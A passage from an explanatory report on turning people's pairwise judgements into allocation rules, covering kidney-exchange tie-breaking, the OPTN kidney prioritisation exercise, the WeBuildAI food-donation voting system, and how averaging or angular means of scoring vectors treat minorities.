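In the example with three pairs, suppose patient 1 is 30, rarely drinks and has skin cancer in remission. Patient 2 is 30, healthy and a heavy drinker, and patient 3 is 70, healthy and rarely drinks. The first solution gives Q = 2. In the second, an exchange between pairs 1 and 2 is worth 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339, and one between pairs 2 and 3 0.103 + 0.070 = 0.173, so pairs 1 and 2 trade and patient 3 keeps waiting. Patient 2's score makes no difference, since that patient gets a kidney in either exchange.

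Suppose instead that the program must choose between a cycle of three pairs and a cycle of two, with one pair in common. Besides the patient in the shared pair, the larger cycle would help two patients with the second-highest-scoring profile, and the smaller cycle would help one patient with the highest. Based on scores alone, the smaller cycle would win by 1 to 0.472, but the adapted program always picks the larger one. Freedman and colleagues considered it inappropriate to use the survey answers for such decisions because participants were never asked to choose between different numbers of patients.

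Another reason to keep Bradley-Terry scores out of the main objective is that they measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much people think the choice matters. If two patients were identical except that one had waited a day longer, nearly everyone might give that patient the kidney, and the model would then assign a score many times higher for a trivial difference. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two profiles, noting that the scores do not imply that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. If a designer put these scores into the main objective, one patient with the top profile would count for more than 14 healthy 70-year-olds who rarely drink, and nothing in the survey suggests that respondents would accept this.

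Using the scores only to break ties reduces the problem but doesn't fully remove it. Tied solutions can differ by several patients, and the program then adds up the patients' scores. It would choose one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile (1.003 in total) over two with the second profile (0.472 in total), though no respondent compared groups of patients. The respondents also imagined a waiting list and a single spare kidney. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor, which some people might think changes what the patients owe each other.

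### What the weights did in simulations

To see what difference the scores would make, Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the standard program and 20 times with the adapted one. They based the simulated patients on those in the US exchange where they could, and otherwise on the general population. Pairs arrived and left each day, and half of the planned matches fell through, as many do in practice.

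Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The totals could have differed, even though both programs find the maximum number of matches every day, because which patients are matched today affects who is left to match tomorrow. The standard program matched every profile at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile, even though its priority rule only breaks ties.

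The effect was concentrated in pairs with a patient of blood type O, a donor of type AB, or both. Such pairs are hard to match because type O patients can take a kidney only from type O donors and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. For all other pairs, the two programs had roughly equal match rates. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer would therefore lose very little under the new rule if the pair's blood types were easy to match, but a good deal if the patient had type O. Respondents never considered blood type, so they can't have intended this. A low score further reduces the chances of patients who were already unlikely to be matched, though one could reply that priority only ever matters where there is a shortage. Freedman and colleagues leave open whether the finding counts for or against setting priorities in this way.

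In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 for the top profile and 0.999 for the next down to 0.993 for the last. How often each profile got a kidney barely changed, and other weights that kept the order also made little difference. They conclude that the effect comes mainly from the order of the profiles.

The three pairs show why. When a tie comes down to one patient against another, any weights that rank the profiles in the same order pick the same patient. The gaps between weights matter only in ties between groups. The original scores favour one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile over two with the second profile, but the evenly spaced weights favour the second pair, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such reversals must have been rare in the simulations or have largely cancelled out. They might be more common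 in a real exchange, which would need many more profiles.

This result means that when a designer uses learned weights only as tie-breakers, the size of the scores, which is the weakest part of the estimate, hardly matters. Size would matter if the program did not have to reach the maximum number of transplants. Evenly spaced weights would still come close to that maximum, since every patient counts for nearly 1, but the original scores could sacrifice many patients for one.

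The simulations also do not test whether the order itself is right. The second profile ranks above the third because respondents objected less to skin cancer in remission than to five drinks a day. The order might have reversed if the profiles had specified three drinks a day, or a cancer that was not in remission. Freedman and colleagues raise respondents' medical knowledge as a concern, since a person who decides how much skin cancer should count ought to know the prognosis. They do not recommend their weights for a real exchange, which would need more detailed attributes and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons. They conclude that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents such a system, and the study supports that.

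### Keeping the disagreement

With a single set of scores, the adapted program always chooses the first profile over the second when they are otherwise tied, even though, by the model's estimate, about one choice in five would favor the second. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey answers to build a program whose choices reflect some of this disagreement.

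The follow-up study assumes that each person has their own list of weights for age, drinking and cancer, and that these lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The centre of the distribution describes typical weights and its spread describes how much people differ. To fit the distribution, a computer calculates how likely a person drawn at random from it would be to give all 28 of one respondent's answers. It does this for every respondent and looks for the distribution that makes the whole set of answers most probable. Unlike the first study, this method takes account of which answers came from the same person. It also preserves the spread, which averaging a separate model of each respondent would remove.

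Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the program draws one list of weights from the distribution and uses it to rate every patient who could receive the new donor's kidney. The list represents the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not those of the donor. The program still considers only solutions with the maximum number of transplants.

Freedman compared this program with the single-score version and an unweighted one in 50 simulated five-year runs. All three matched about 62% of patients. The single-score version almost always matched patients with the top profile. The new program also favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly, and sometimes put an unpopular one first.

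The study measures success by the average rank of the patients who received a kidney. A rank of 1 means that the patient had the best of the eight profiles according to the list drawn for that donor. The median over the runs was 3.24 for the new program, 3.66 for the single-score version and 4.06 for the unweighted one. Freedman takes this as evidence that the new program satisfies people's preferences better. But the comparison favours the new program, because only that program uses the drawn lists to choose patients, and the study then scores all three programs by those lists. A more convincing test would show new respondents the outcomes or the procedures and ask which they find fairer.

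One justification for using chance is that it gives minorities an influence they would not have under a fixed set of scores, since a view held by a fifth of the population should shape roughly a fifth of the draws. However, two patients with the same profile can fare differently because the program drew different lists. That may be acceptable, given that the standard program also breaks ties arbitrarily. The new random error that the program adds to each rating is harder to defend. In a model of survey answers, this error covers slips and anything else the attributes do not explain, but in the exchange it can determine who gets a kidney, although it represents nobody's view of fairness.

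### The US network's comparisons of values

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes US policy for allocating organs from deceased donors. Unlike Freedman and colleagues, it collected pairwise comparisons to write actual policy. Its rules for kidneys sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The network planned to replace these classes with a composite score, a project it calls continuous distribution, so it needed to decide how much each part of the score should count.

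It put the question to the transplant community between January and March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the answers of 431 participants. The exercise compared eight attributes, which make 28 pairs, as in the study with online respondents. It described each attribute as a patient, such as one who had waited 10 to 15 years or one who was a short drive from the donor hospital. For each pair, participants chose the more important attribute and then rated how much more important it was (OPTN, 2022). The scale ran from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance.

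This method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, treats the ratings as ratios. Suppose a participant considers urgency three times as important as waiting time, waiting time twice as important as nearness, and urgency six times as important as nearness. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. If the ratings contradict each other, the method finds the weights that fit them best. These weights reflect how much people say each attribute matters, which is closer to what a designer needs for trade-offs than a Bradley-Terry score, which reflects how many people agree. However, the method requires people to know what they mean by "six times as important" and to mean roughly the same thing by it.

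Medical urgency (the patient has no way left to receive dialysis) ranked first overall, and placement efficiency (nearness to the donor hospital) ranked last. Participants were divided over whether children or past organ donors should have more priority. For most pairs, preferences were only moderate or roughly balanced. Several participants commented that nearness should count for more when the kidney is of lower quality, because a long journey harms such kidneys more, but a fixed weight cannot vary with kidney quality.

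About 65% of the participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% belonged to the general public or other groups. Larkin warns that the overall results lean towards hospital staff and gives a second version that counts six groups equally. The report also includes a reminder to the network's committees that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". The participants knew far more about transplants than online workers do, but many had a professional interest in how the rules would affect their own hospitals.

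The kidney committee was to consider the participants' weights alongside its own priorities and federal law, and then choose which options to simulate, so the weights did not go directly into the score. By June 2025 the draft score had ten attributes, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2025). For each attribute, a rating scale turns a patient's situation into a number, and the program multiplies that number by the attribute's weight. If waiting time had a weight of 10 and a patient were halfway up the scale, waiting would add 5 points. "Donor modifiers" then change the effect of certain attributes depending on the kidney offered, which could accommodate the comments about nearness and kidney quality.

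To find the weights, the committee set a goal for each attribute, such as keeping high priority for former living donors. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned the goals into an optimisation problem and examined some 50,000 simulated policies. In September 2023 the network's board also told the committee to concentrate on reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of the official order. Both are largely problems of placing kidneys in time, and participants had ranked placement efficiency last among the attributes. With so many steps in between, it is hard to say how much the 431 participants would have influenced the final weights.

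The score has not taken effect for kidneys. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered a pause in all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), the pause is to last until the network has dealt with allocation out of sequence. The minutes also record that at least one committee member was disappointed and argued that both efforts could go ahead together. Proposals for dealing with out-of-sequence allocation were still "conceptual" in January 2026, according to a board summary from OPTN (2026), and the April summary from OPTN (2026) describes efforts as ongoing. The government's new kidney plan of October 2026 is not a rule, as the law firm Mintz notes in *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026). The network itself is also being rebuilt. Lungs already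 have a composite allocation score, and HRSA reports that emergency changes to it took effect in 2026.

The reason for the pause matters for any learned priority rule, because better weights can't help a patient ranked below the point where the people placing a kidney stop following the list. Yu (2026) reports in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of sequence in 2024, a 10- to 17-fold increase since 2020. The median point of departure from the list also moved up, from 393rd place to 28th.

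## How can models of stakeholders vote on each food donation?

In the kidney studies, people's answers set the priority weights once, and a program then applied them to every patient. Virtual democracy instead simulates a new election for every case. A model fitted to each voter's earlier choices predicts how that person would rank the new options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings into one. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe the ideal as reaching the same result as an election in which the voters ranked the options themselves.

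Lee and colleagues had models of stakeholders vote on each donation in WeBuildAI, a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation, and a volunteer drives the food there. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reports that the coordinator, pressed for time, often chose organisations that she happened to remember or that usually answered the phone. In records from 2018, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Staff wanted a fairer distribution but were unsure how much extra driving it was worth.

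### Who voted, and on what

The system had 23 voters: three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Apart from the employees, all had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. All but one were white. Fifteen completed every session. The other eight left partway through because their schedules or jobs changed, but their models still voted.

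The people who eat the food had no vote, so pantry and shelter staff represented their interests. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where their food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. This is a serious gap in a system meant to respond to need, and it was avoidable, since researchers on the 2017 study had interviewed five clients while they waited at a food pantry.

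That study also supplied the factors on which the models vote. The researchers kept those that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed:

- the travel time from the donor;
- the number of clients the organisation serves;
- the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood;
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over the past three months;
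- whether the food is of a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat.

They left out each organisation's type and address, which might have led participants to guess at its clients' race, gender or age.

### Two models of each person

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. Thirteen later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers used these answers to estimate a scoring vector for each person. They did this with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but assumes that the random part of each judgement follows a bell curve. More complicated models, including neural networks, predicted the answers less well, probably because each person gave so few answers.

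Participants could then write a second model by hand, giving points for each factor, such as more points the longer an organisation had waited. They tried this model on a few comparisons and adjusted it. Finally, they answered 50 new questions and saw where the two models disagreed with each other or with their answers. Without being told which model was which, they picked the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the learned model, and five chose the one they had written.

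For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the fresh answers on average and the hand-written ones 78%. The learned model did better for ten of them, but its accuracy ranged from 94% down to 56%, barely better than chance. The volunteer with the 56% model had written a rule that predicted 80% of her answers. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, because many participants had retrained theirs after writing their rules, so the retrained models reflected their most recent thinking.

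Not all participants chose their model by accuracy alone. One participant from a recipient organisation preferred his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A 412 Food Rescue employee wrote a rule that favoured organisations in poor areas. Her comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and the model learned from them gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her case suggests that the fairness preferences researchers find depend partly on how they ask.

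Lee and colleagues also assume that when a participant prefers one recipient to another, the participant believes that this choice would do more good for society. The experiments on self-interest showed that this is not safe to assume when voters have a stake. The researchers argue that participants could hardly manipulate the system for their own benefit, since each model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a model that favours large organisations will repeatedly help a large pantry, even if the pantry's employee cannot foresee any particular donation. Some evidence suggests that not every participant voted out of self-interest. The employees had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, from one that mainly weighed travel time to one that gave the recipients' needs equal weight.

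### Counting the predicted ballots

Suppose that organisations A, B and C can all take a delivery of bread, and that there are five voters. The models predict that three of them would rank the organisations A, B, C and the other two B, C, A. A majority puts A first. Under the Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, the totals are

A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

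B gets the bread because every voter ranks it first or second, whereas two voters rank A last.

If C is closed that afternoon, only A and B are on the ballot and A wins by 3 points to 2. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is open, even though C could not have won. This is how the Borda count violates Arrow's last condition in practice. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) makes the related point that separate votes on each case can produce inconsistent decisions.

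WeBuildAI also gives some voters more influence than others. All participants but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They reasoned that the employees know the whole operation, while donors have no part in it once the food leaves their premises. The donors agreed that their own group should have the least influence, or no more than any other group.

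The software divides each group's votes equally among its members. Each employee therefore has about 15 votes, each person from a recipient organisation 3, each volunteer slightly over 3 and each donor slightly under 2. In the bread example, suppose the three voters who rank A first are the employees and the other two come from recipient organisations. The employees then have 46 votes together, and the other two have 6. A scores 92 points, B scores 58 and C scores 6, so A now wins.

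Three employees hold nearly half the votes in a system meant to correct their own organisation's habits. Giving experienced staff more influence is reasonable, and most of the people who chose the group weights were not employees. The employees' models put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on the other factors, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally. The choice of group weights therefore affects how far the system favours poor neighbourhoods.

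For each donation, the program takes about five seconds to rank the organisations and shows the dispatcher the top twelve. It displays each one's Borda score, the average rank each group gave it and any factors on which it stands out. Noothigattu and colleagues had to merge their 1.3 million voter models into a summary because a car about to crash has no time to collect a vote from each model. 412 Food Rescue did not need to merge its models because it had only 23 voters and could wait a few seconds for the result.

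### Why the Borda count withstands random errors

The models will sometimes rank organisations differently from the people they represent. Kahng and colleagues therefore asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assume that every voter has a true ranking and that the model produces a noisy copy of it. The chance of a particular predicted ranking is

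P = φ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the noise, and Z makes the chances add up to 1. This is the Mallows model. Statisticians usually apply it to many noisy views of a single true ranking, but Kahng and colleagues give each voter a true ranking of their own.

Suppose a voter's true ranking is A, B, C and φ is 0.5. The model then gets the whole ranking right 38% of the time and reverses it 5% of the time. It orders A and B correctly 67% of the time and A and C correctly 76% of the time, because options that are closer together in the true ranking are easier to confuse.

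Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to this kind of noise. If the true scores of two options differ by enough points per voter, the predicted scores will very probably put them in the same order. The chance of a mistake is at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters and ε (epsilon) is any small number the designer chooses. This bound shrinks exponentially as voters are added. A smaller ε or less accurate models require a larger difference in scores.

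The proof relies on models rarely moving an option far from its true place. The chance that a model puts an option at least s places too low is at most φ^s / (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, this bound is about 6% for five places and 0.2% for ten. An option's Borda score depends only on its places in the rankings. Two options with well-separated average scores can swap only if the leader's average falls a lot or the other's rises a lot. For that to happen, either many models must misplace an option in the same direction, or a few must misplace it very badly. If the models err independently, the chance of this is the product of many small chances.

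By contrast, Kahng and colleagues prove that rules that follow head-to-head majorities whenever these form a ranking without a cycle can give the wrong result even when the true majorities are large. Their counterexample resembles the bread election, with more voters and more options. Suppose 100 voters rank ten organisations. Sixty put A first and B second, and the other 40 put B first and A last, so the true result is 60 to 40 for A. With φ at 0.5, the models of the 60 reverse A and B a third of the time, which leaves A with about 40 votes. The models of the 40 almost never reverse them, because A and B are at opposite ends of the ranking. The predicted result is therefore about 60 to 40 for B. Adding voters in the same proportions makes this mistake more certain, because nearly all the errors favour B.

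The Borda count picks B both times, by 840 points to 540 on the true rankings and by roughly 760 to 520 on the predicted ones. Prediction errors therefore don't change the winner, but B is not necessarily the right winner. For somebody who believes that A should win because 60 of the 100 voters put it first, the Borda count is reliably wrong. Switching to majority rule would help only if the models put options ranked next to each other, such as A and B, in the right order more than about 83% of the time.

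Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When the voters' true rankings were all fairly similar and the noise parameter φ was 0.3 or less, the Borda count never swapped two options. With more noise it did swap some, but the chance of a swap fell quickly as the true difference in the options' scores grew.

It is unclear how much protection this gives 412 Food Rescue, because the theorem does not specify how large a lead is safe with 23 voters and several hundred organisations. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food donation models at about 90%, but in Lee and colleagues' study the average would have been 86% even if every participant had used the more accurate of their two models. These tests also used random pairs, and close competitors for a real donation are probably harder to rank. Unequal votes weaken the protection further. Three employees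 hold 46% of the votes, so the 23 models cancel out independent errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted models would.

### When the models make the same mistake

The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful part of the theory. The proof multiplies the voters' chances of error together, which is valid only if an error in one model doesn't make an error in another more likely. But all the models use the same factors, and most use the same kind of formula. If a shelter has no kitchen and none of the factors records this, every model may rank it too high for a delivery of raw meat. If each model ranks it ten places too high, its average Borda score will be ten points too high, however many voters there are.

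In the food study, several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. A learned model with a single weight for size can favour large or small organisations, but it cannot rank medium-sized ones highest. The researchers tried curved formulas that could, but with so little data these were slightly less accurate overall. The learned models of these participants therefore probably all tend to underrate medium-sized organisations.

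Even a modest correlation between the models' errors makes the average score much less accurate. With 23 equally weighted and independent models, the typical error in an average score is about 21% of a single model's error, and it keeps falling as models are added. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.2, it can't fall below about 45%, however many models are added. The Borda count may still be a sensible choice then, but the theorem no longer guarantees its result.

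Checking each model's accuracy does not reveal this problem, because two sets of models can be equally accurate when one set's errors are independent and the other's are shared. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for online platforms where thousands of people vote on one another's opinions. Nobody can vote on every opinion, so software predicts the missing votes. Models with comparable accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of agreement and disagreement. Designers should therefore also compare predicted election results with real ones. At 412 Food Rescue, they could ask all 23 participants to rank the same few sets of organisations and check whether the models' votes produce the same winners as the participants' rankings.

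### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had handled over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual decisions and with a random draw among eligible organisations.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voter models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
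| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of the donations under the dispatchers and about 20% under the voter models. The random draw spread donations more evenly still, with an index of 32, but it did not favour poorer areas.

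In the simulation, the voter models shared the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. But the simulation checked only whether an organisation was open and accepted that type of food, while dispatchers also had to find an organisation that answered the phone and a volunteer willing to make the trip. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in practice.

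The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from the votes. A program that just tracked who had waited longest would probably spread donations more evenly than an overworked dispatcher relying on memory. Isolating the effect of the votes would have required comparing the system with a simple scoring rule written by the staff, using the same data.

### What participants thought of it

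In interviews, all participants said that including several groups and prioritising fairness improved their trust in the algorithm and in 412 Food Rescue. Eight came to view the organisation more favourably or sympathetically, some because they had found the decisions difficult themselves. The employees discovered that they disagreed about how much poverty and an organisation's size should matter.

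Seeing other people's models could also reduce trust. One volunteer learned that the employees gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because it was made collectively, but she trusted the organisation less. She also wondered whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

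These interviews are weak evidence that virtual democracy in particular creates trust. The participants had volunteered and spent several hours on the project, and the interviewers belonged to the team that had built the system. There was no comparison group that used an algorithm designed in another way. Participants liked the Borda count, but three had trouble thinking of an alternative. Nearly all were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final decision. One employee explained that a computer will never know that somebody at a certain organisation loves peaches and bakes them into pies.

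### What became of the system

Lee and colleagues built the ranking tool into the software that 412 Food Rescue was already using, but in their 2019 paper they describe field deployment as the next step. Kahng and colleagues, also in 2019, describe the system as implemented but give no results from live use. Procaccia, who worked on both studies, still relied on the test with past donations when he taught the project in spring 2026.

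412 Food Rescue now uses a tool that grew out of this collaboration. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of a software platform for food rescue organisations across North America and is listed among Food Rescue Hero's updates for 2024. Suggested Nonprofits removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby or haven't received food for a while, but the dispatcher still decides where the food goes. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue reports that the tool helps staff send food to newer and underserved organisations and spend less time looking for recipients.

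Food Rescue Hero says it identified the factors through research with Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI. Its description of the tool mentions no voter models, ballots or group weights, so the ranking appears to come from an ordinary formula. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the available statistics don't cover every area the platform serves. The factors that mattered most to the disappointed volunteer may therefore no longer be included.

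A formula might be more practical for a platform like this. In 2023, its partner organisations used it to send food to almost 3,000 nonprofits. With virtual democracy, each partner would have to recruit voters and keep the models of them up to date, or else let people in Pittsburgh decide how other cities share their food.

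## How can different people's scoring rules be combined into one?

Instead of relying on a manager for a formula that serves many cities, researchers could estimate a scoring vector for each participant, merge the vectors once, and use the result for every delivery without further voting. This is one of three ways to turn many people's answers into collective decisions.

| Route | Example | Information lost | Main gain |
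|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all answers and fit one model | Kidney tie-breaking scores | Who gave which answer | Needs few answers per person |
| Average the individual scoring vectors | Moral Machine | How far people differ | Each person counts once |
| Let each person's model vote in every case | WeBuildAI | How strongly each person prefers an option | Opposing camps stay visible |

The first two routes produce a short list of weights that anyone can read and use to compute a candidate's score by hand. That score stays the same whoever else is competing. With voting afresh, the result can depend on which other candidates are included, as the bread election showed when C was closed. An organisation would also need all the voters' models to check a result. The drawback of pooling is that people who answer more questions get more influence. Someone with 150 answers counts about three times as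 much as someone with 50.

### Averaging the Moral Machine voters

Noothigattu and colleagues combined voters' models by averaging the weights that voters put on each feature of a crash, such as the number of victims. The car would then choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

They also prove that if a designer applies a voting rule to the averaged model, the highest-scoring option always wins or ties for first place, which seems to settle which voting rule to use. This holds for the Borda count, for counting only first places, and for any other rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Under the Borda count, removing an option also can't change the choice among those that remain.

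But the voting rules give the same result only because the averaged model contains no camps. In the bread election, majority rule and the Borda count chose different winners because the voters fell into two camps. The averaged model replaces those camps with a single typical voter who sometimes wavers, which discards the disagreement that made the choice of rule matter.

### What averaging does to a minority

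Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how such an average affects a minority. In their simple model, everyone in the majority shares one scoring vector and everyone in the minority shares another. Doubling all the weights in a vector doesn't change how it ranks the options, so only its direction matters. The researchers therefore gave every vector a length of 1, which also prevents people who answer more consistently from having more influence on the average.

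Disagreement then becomes an angle. Two people with the same priorities have vectors 0 degrees apart, and two who disagree about every pair have vectors 180 degrees apart. In between,

share of pairs they rank the same way = 1 − angle / 180

We can picture the difference between two candidates as an arrow. A voter prefers the first candidate if the arrow points within 90 degrees of the voter's vector. For two voters with vectors 60 degrees apart, the arrows on which they disagree fill two wedges of 60 degrees each. If arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the voters disagree on 120/360, or a third, of all pairs of candidates.

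Suppose a food charity scores organisations on size and local poverty, measured on comparable scales. A 60% majority wants food to go to large organisations and ignores poverty, so its vector is (1, 0). The other 40% prefer small organisations and care slightly about poverty, with a vector of (−0.98, 0.17). The two vectors are 170 degrees apart. Their weighted average is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.98, 0.17) = (0.21, 0.07)

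which lies about 19 degrees from the majority's vector and 151 from the minority's. The resulting rule agrees with the majority on about 90% of pairs and with the minority on about 16%. Even the 16% is flattering, because it includes pairs on which the two groups agree anyway. Feffer and colleagues count only disputed pairs, and the minority wins about 11% of those.

The minority does this badly because its weights on size mostly cancel against the majority's, and what remains points the majority's way. The problem is much milder when the groups are less opposed:

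| Angle between the groups | Disputed pairs won by the 40% | All pairs on which the rule agrees with the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 39% | 80% |
| 90° | 37% | 69% |
| 120° | 34% | 56% |
| 150° | 26% | 38% |
| 170° | 11% | 16% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

Smaller minorities do even worse. At 170 degrees, a group with 10% of the voters wins fewer than 1% of disputed pairs. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's pooled answers does not help either. If everyone answers consistently and equally often, and the questions cover all directions evenly, the fitted model points in exactly the same direction as the average.

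### When voters misreport their views

The minority can gain by lying. If it reports a vector 132 degrees from the majority's instead of 170, less of its weight cancels out. The average moves from 19 to 42 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 25% of disputed pairs instead of 11%. A 40% minority can't do better than this against an honest majority. Feffer and colleagues show that a minority with a share α of voters can pull the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most the angle whose sine is α / (1 − α). For a 10% minority, that angle is only 6 degrees.

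Whatever the minority reports, the majority can do better by choosing a report that puts the average exactly on its own true vector. Suppose the groups' true vectors are 120 degrees apart. If the minority reports a vector 90 degrees from the majority's true vector, the majority can report one 42 degrees to the other side. The sideways components then cancel in the average, and the majority wins every disputed pair, compared with 66% when everybody is honest. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium has the same winner.

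With a 60/40 split, however, an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than about 138 degrees apart. At 170 degrees, the minority can always respond by pulling the average round from the opposite side, which forces the majority to adjust, so the reports never settle.

This analysis requires voters to know the size of each group and the direction of the average, and to be able to report any vector they like. To misreport a vector through pairwise comparisons, a voter would have to answer dozens of them as if they held a particular different view. The result for honest voters is therefore more worrying, because it doesn't depend on strategic voting.

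Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. One takes the median of the voters' weights on each feature. No individual can gain by lying under this rule, but with two groups the majority wins every dispute even if everybody is honest. The other, random dictatorship, picks one voter at random and uses that person's weights. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the 40% minority wins 40% of disputed pairs on average. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance for important decisions. Drawing only once lets one group win every dispute permanently, while drawing again for each case, as in Freedman's later kidney program, can treat two identical patients differently.

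### Averaging angles instead of weights

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues look for a fixed list of weights that gives each group its share without a lottery. Their standard, individual proportionality, requires a group making up a given share of voters to agree with at least that share of the rule's pairwise rankings. The long-run version requires this only on average over many batches of candidates.

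Their solution is the angular mean, the vector θ that makes

Σ α_i · angle(θ, θ_i)²

as small as possible, where θ_i is the vector of group i and α_i is the group's share of the voters. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, does the same with straight-line distances between the tips of the vectors. That small change matters because straight-line distance hardly grows as vectors approach opposition. At 151 degrees, two tips are already 97% as far apart as they can be, so the arithmetic mean has little reason to move towards a strongly opposed group. When the distance is an angle, every extra degree counts.

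With only two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their vectors in proportion to their votes. In the food example, it lies 0.4 × 170 = 68 degrees from the majority's vector and 102 from the minority's. It agrees with the majority on about 62% of pairs and with the minority on about 43%, so both get at least their share. On disputed pairs, the majority wins exactly 60% and the minority 40%. Choosing a new random dictator for each case would produce the same percentages, but would require a lottery.

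However, the angular mean gives odd weights, 0.37 on size and 0.93 on poverty, even though the majority gave poverty no weight and the minority gave it little. The two groups' views on size largely offset each other, so a factor that neither cares much about determines most of the decisions. The method would give the same weight to an irrelevant second factor, such as the organisation's distance from the river, although the result could be defended in this case because nobody objects to helping poorer areas.

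### Why every group gets its share

Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is within (1 − α_i) × 180 degrees of each group i's vector. By the formula for agreement, each group agrees with the angular mean on at least a share α_i of the pairs. Mathematicians already knew this for two features, where the vectors lie on a circle, and the new proof covers any number of features.

The argument is by contradiction. A group with 40% of the votes should be at most 108 degrees from the collective vector. Suppose it were 120 degrees away, and we rotated the collective vector 144 degrees (0.4 × 360) directly away from it. On a flat surface, the group would then be 264 degrees away. The weighted sum of squared distances would rise by 144², or 20,736, because the groups' pulls balance at the minimum. Distances on a sphere are never longer than on a flat surface, so this figure can't understate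 the rise for the other groups. The group itself would be only 96 degrees away (360 − 264), because the shorter route to it now goes round the other side of the sphere. Its contribution to the sum is therefore 0.4 × (264² − 96²) = 24,192 lower than on a flat surface, which is more than the rise. The rotation has reduced the sum, so the starting point can't have been the minimum.

The angular mean has no general formula, so a computer has to search for it step by step. The search may stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, although the arithmetic mean is usually a good place to start. A small error does little harm, because a vector 9 degrees from the true angular mean reduces anyone's agreement by at most 5 percentage points.

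The theorem also assumes that people's true vectors are known, but voters can also manipulate the angular mean by misreporting their own. If the groups are 120 degrees apart and the majority is honest, the minority can report a vector almost opposite to the majority's and win about 60% of disputed pairs instead of 40%. If the majority exaggerates and the minority is honest, the majority wins about 90%.

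### Why no fixed list of weights works in every batch

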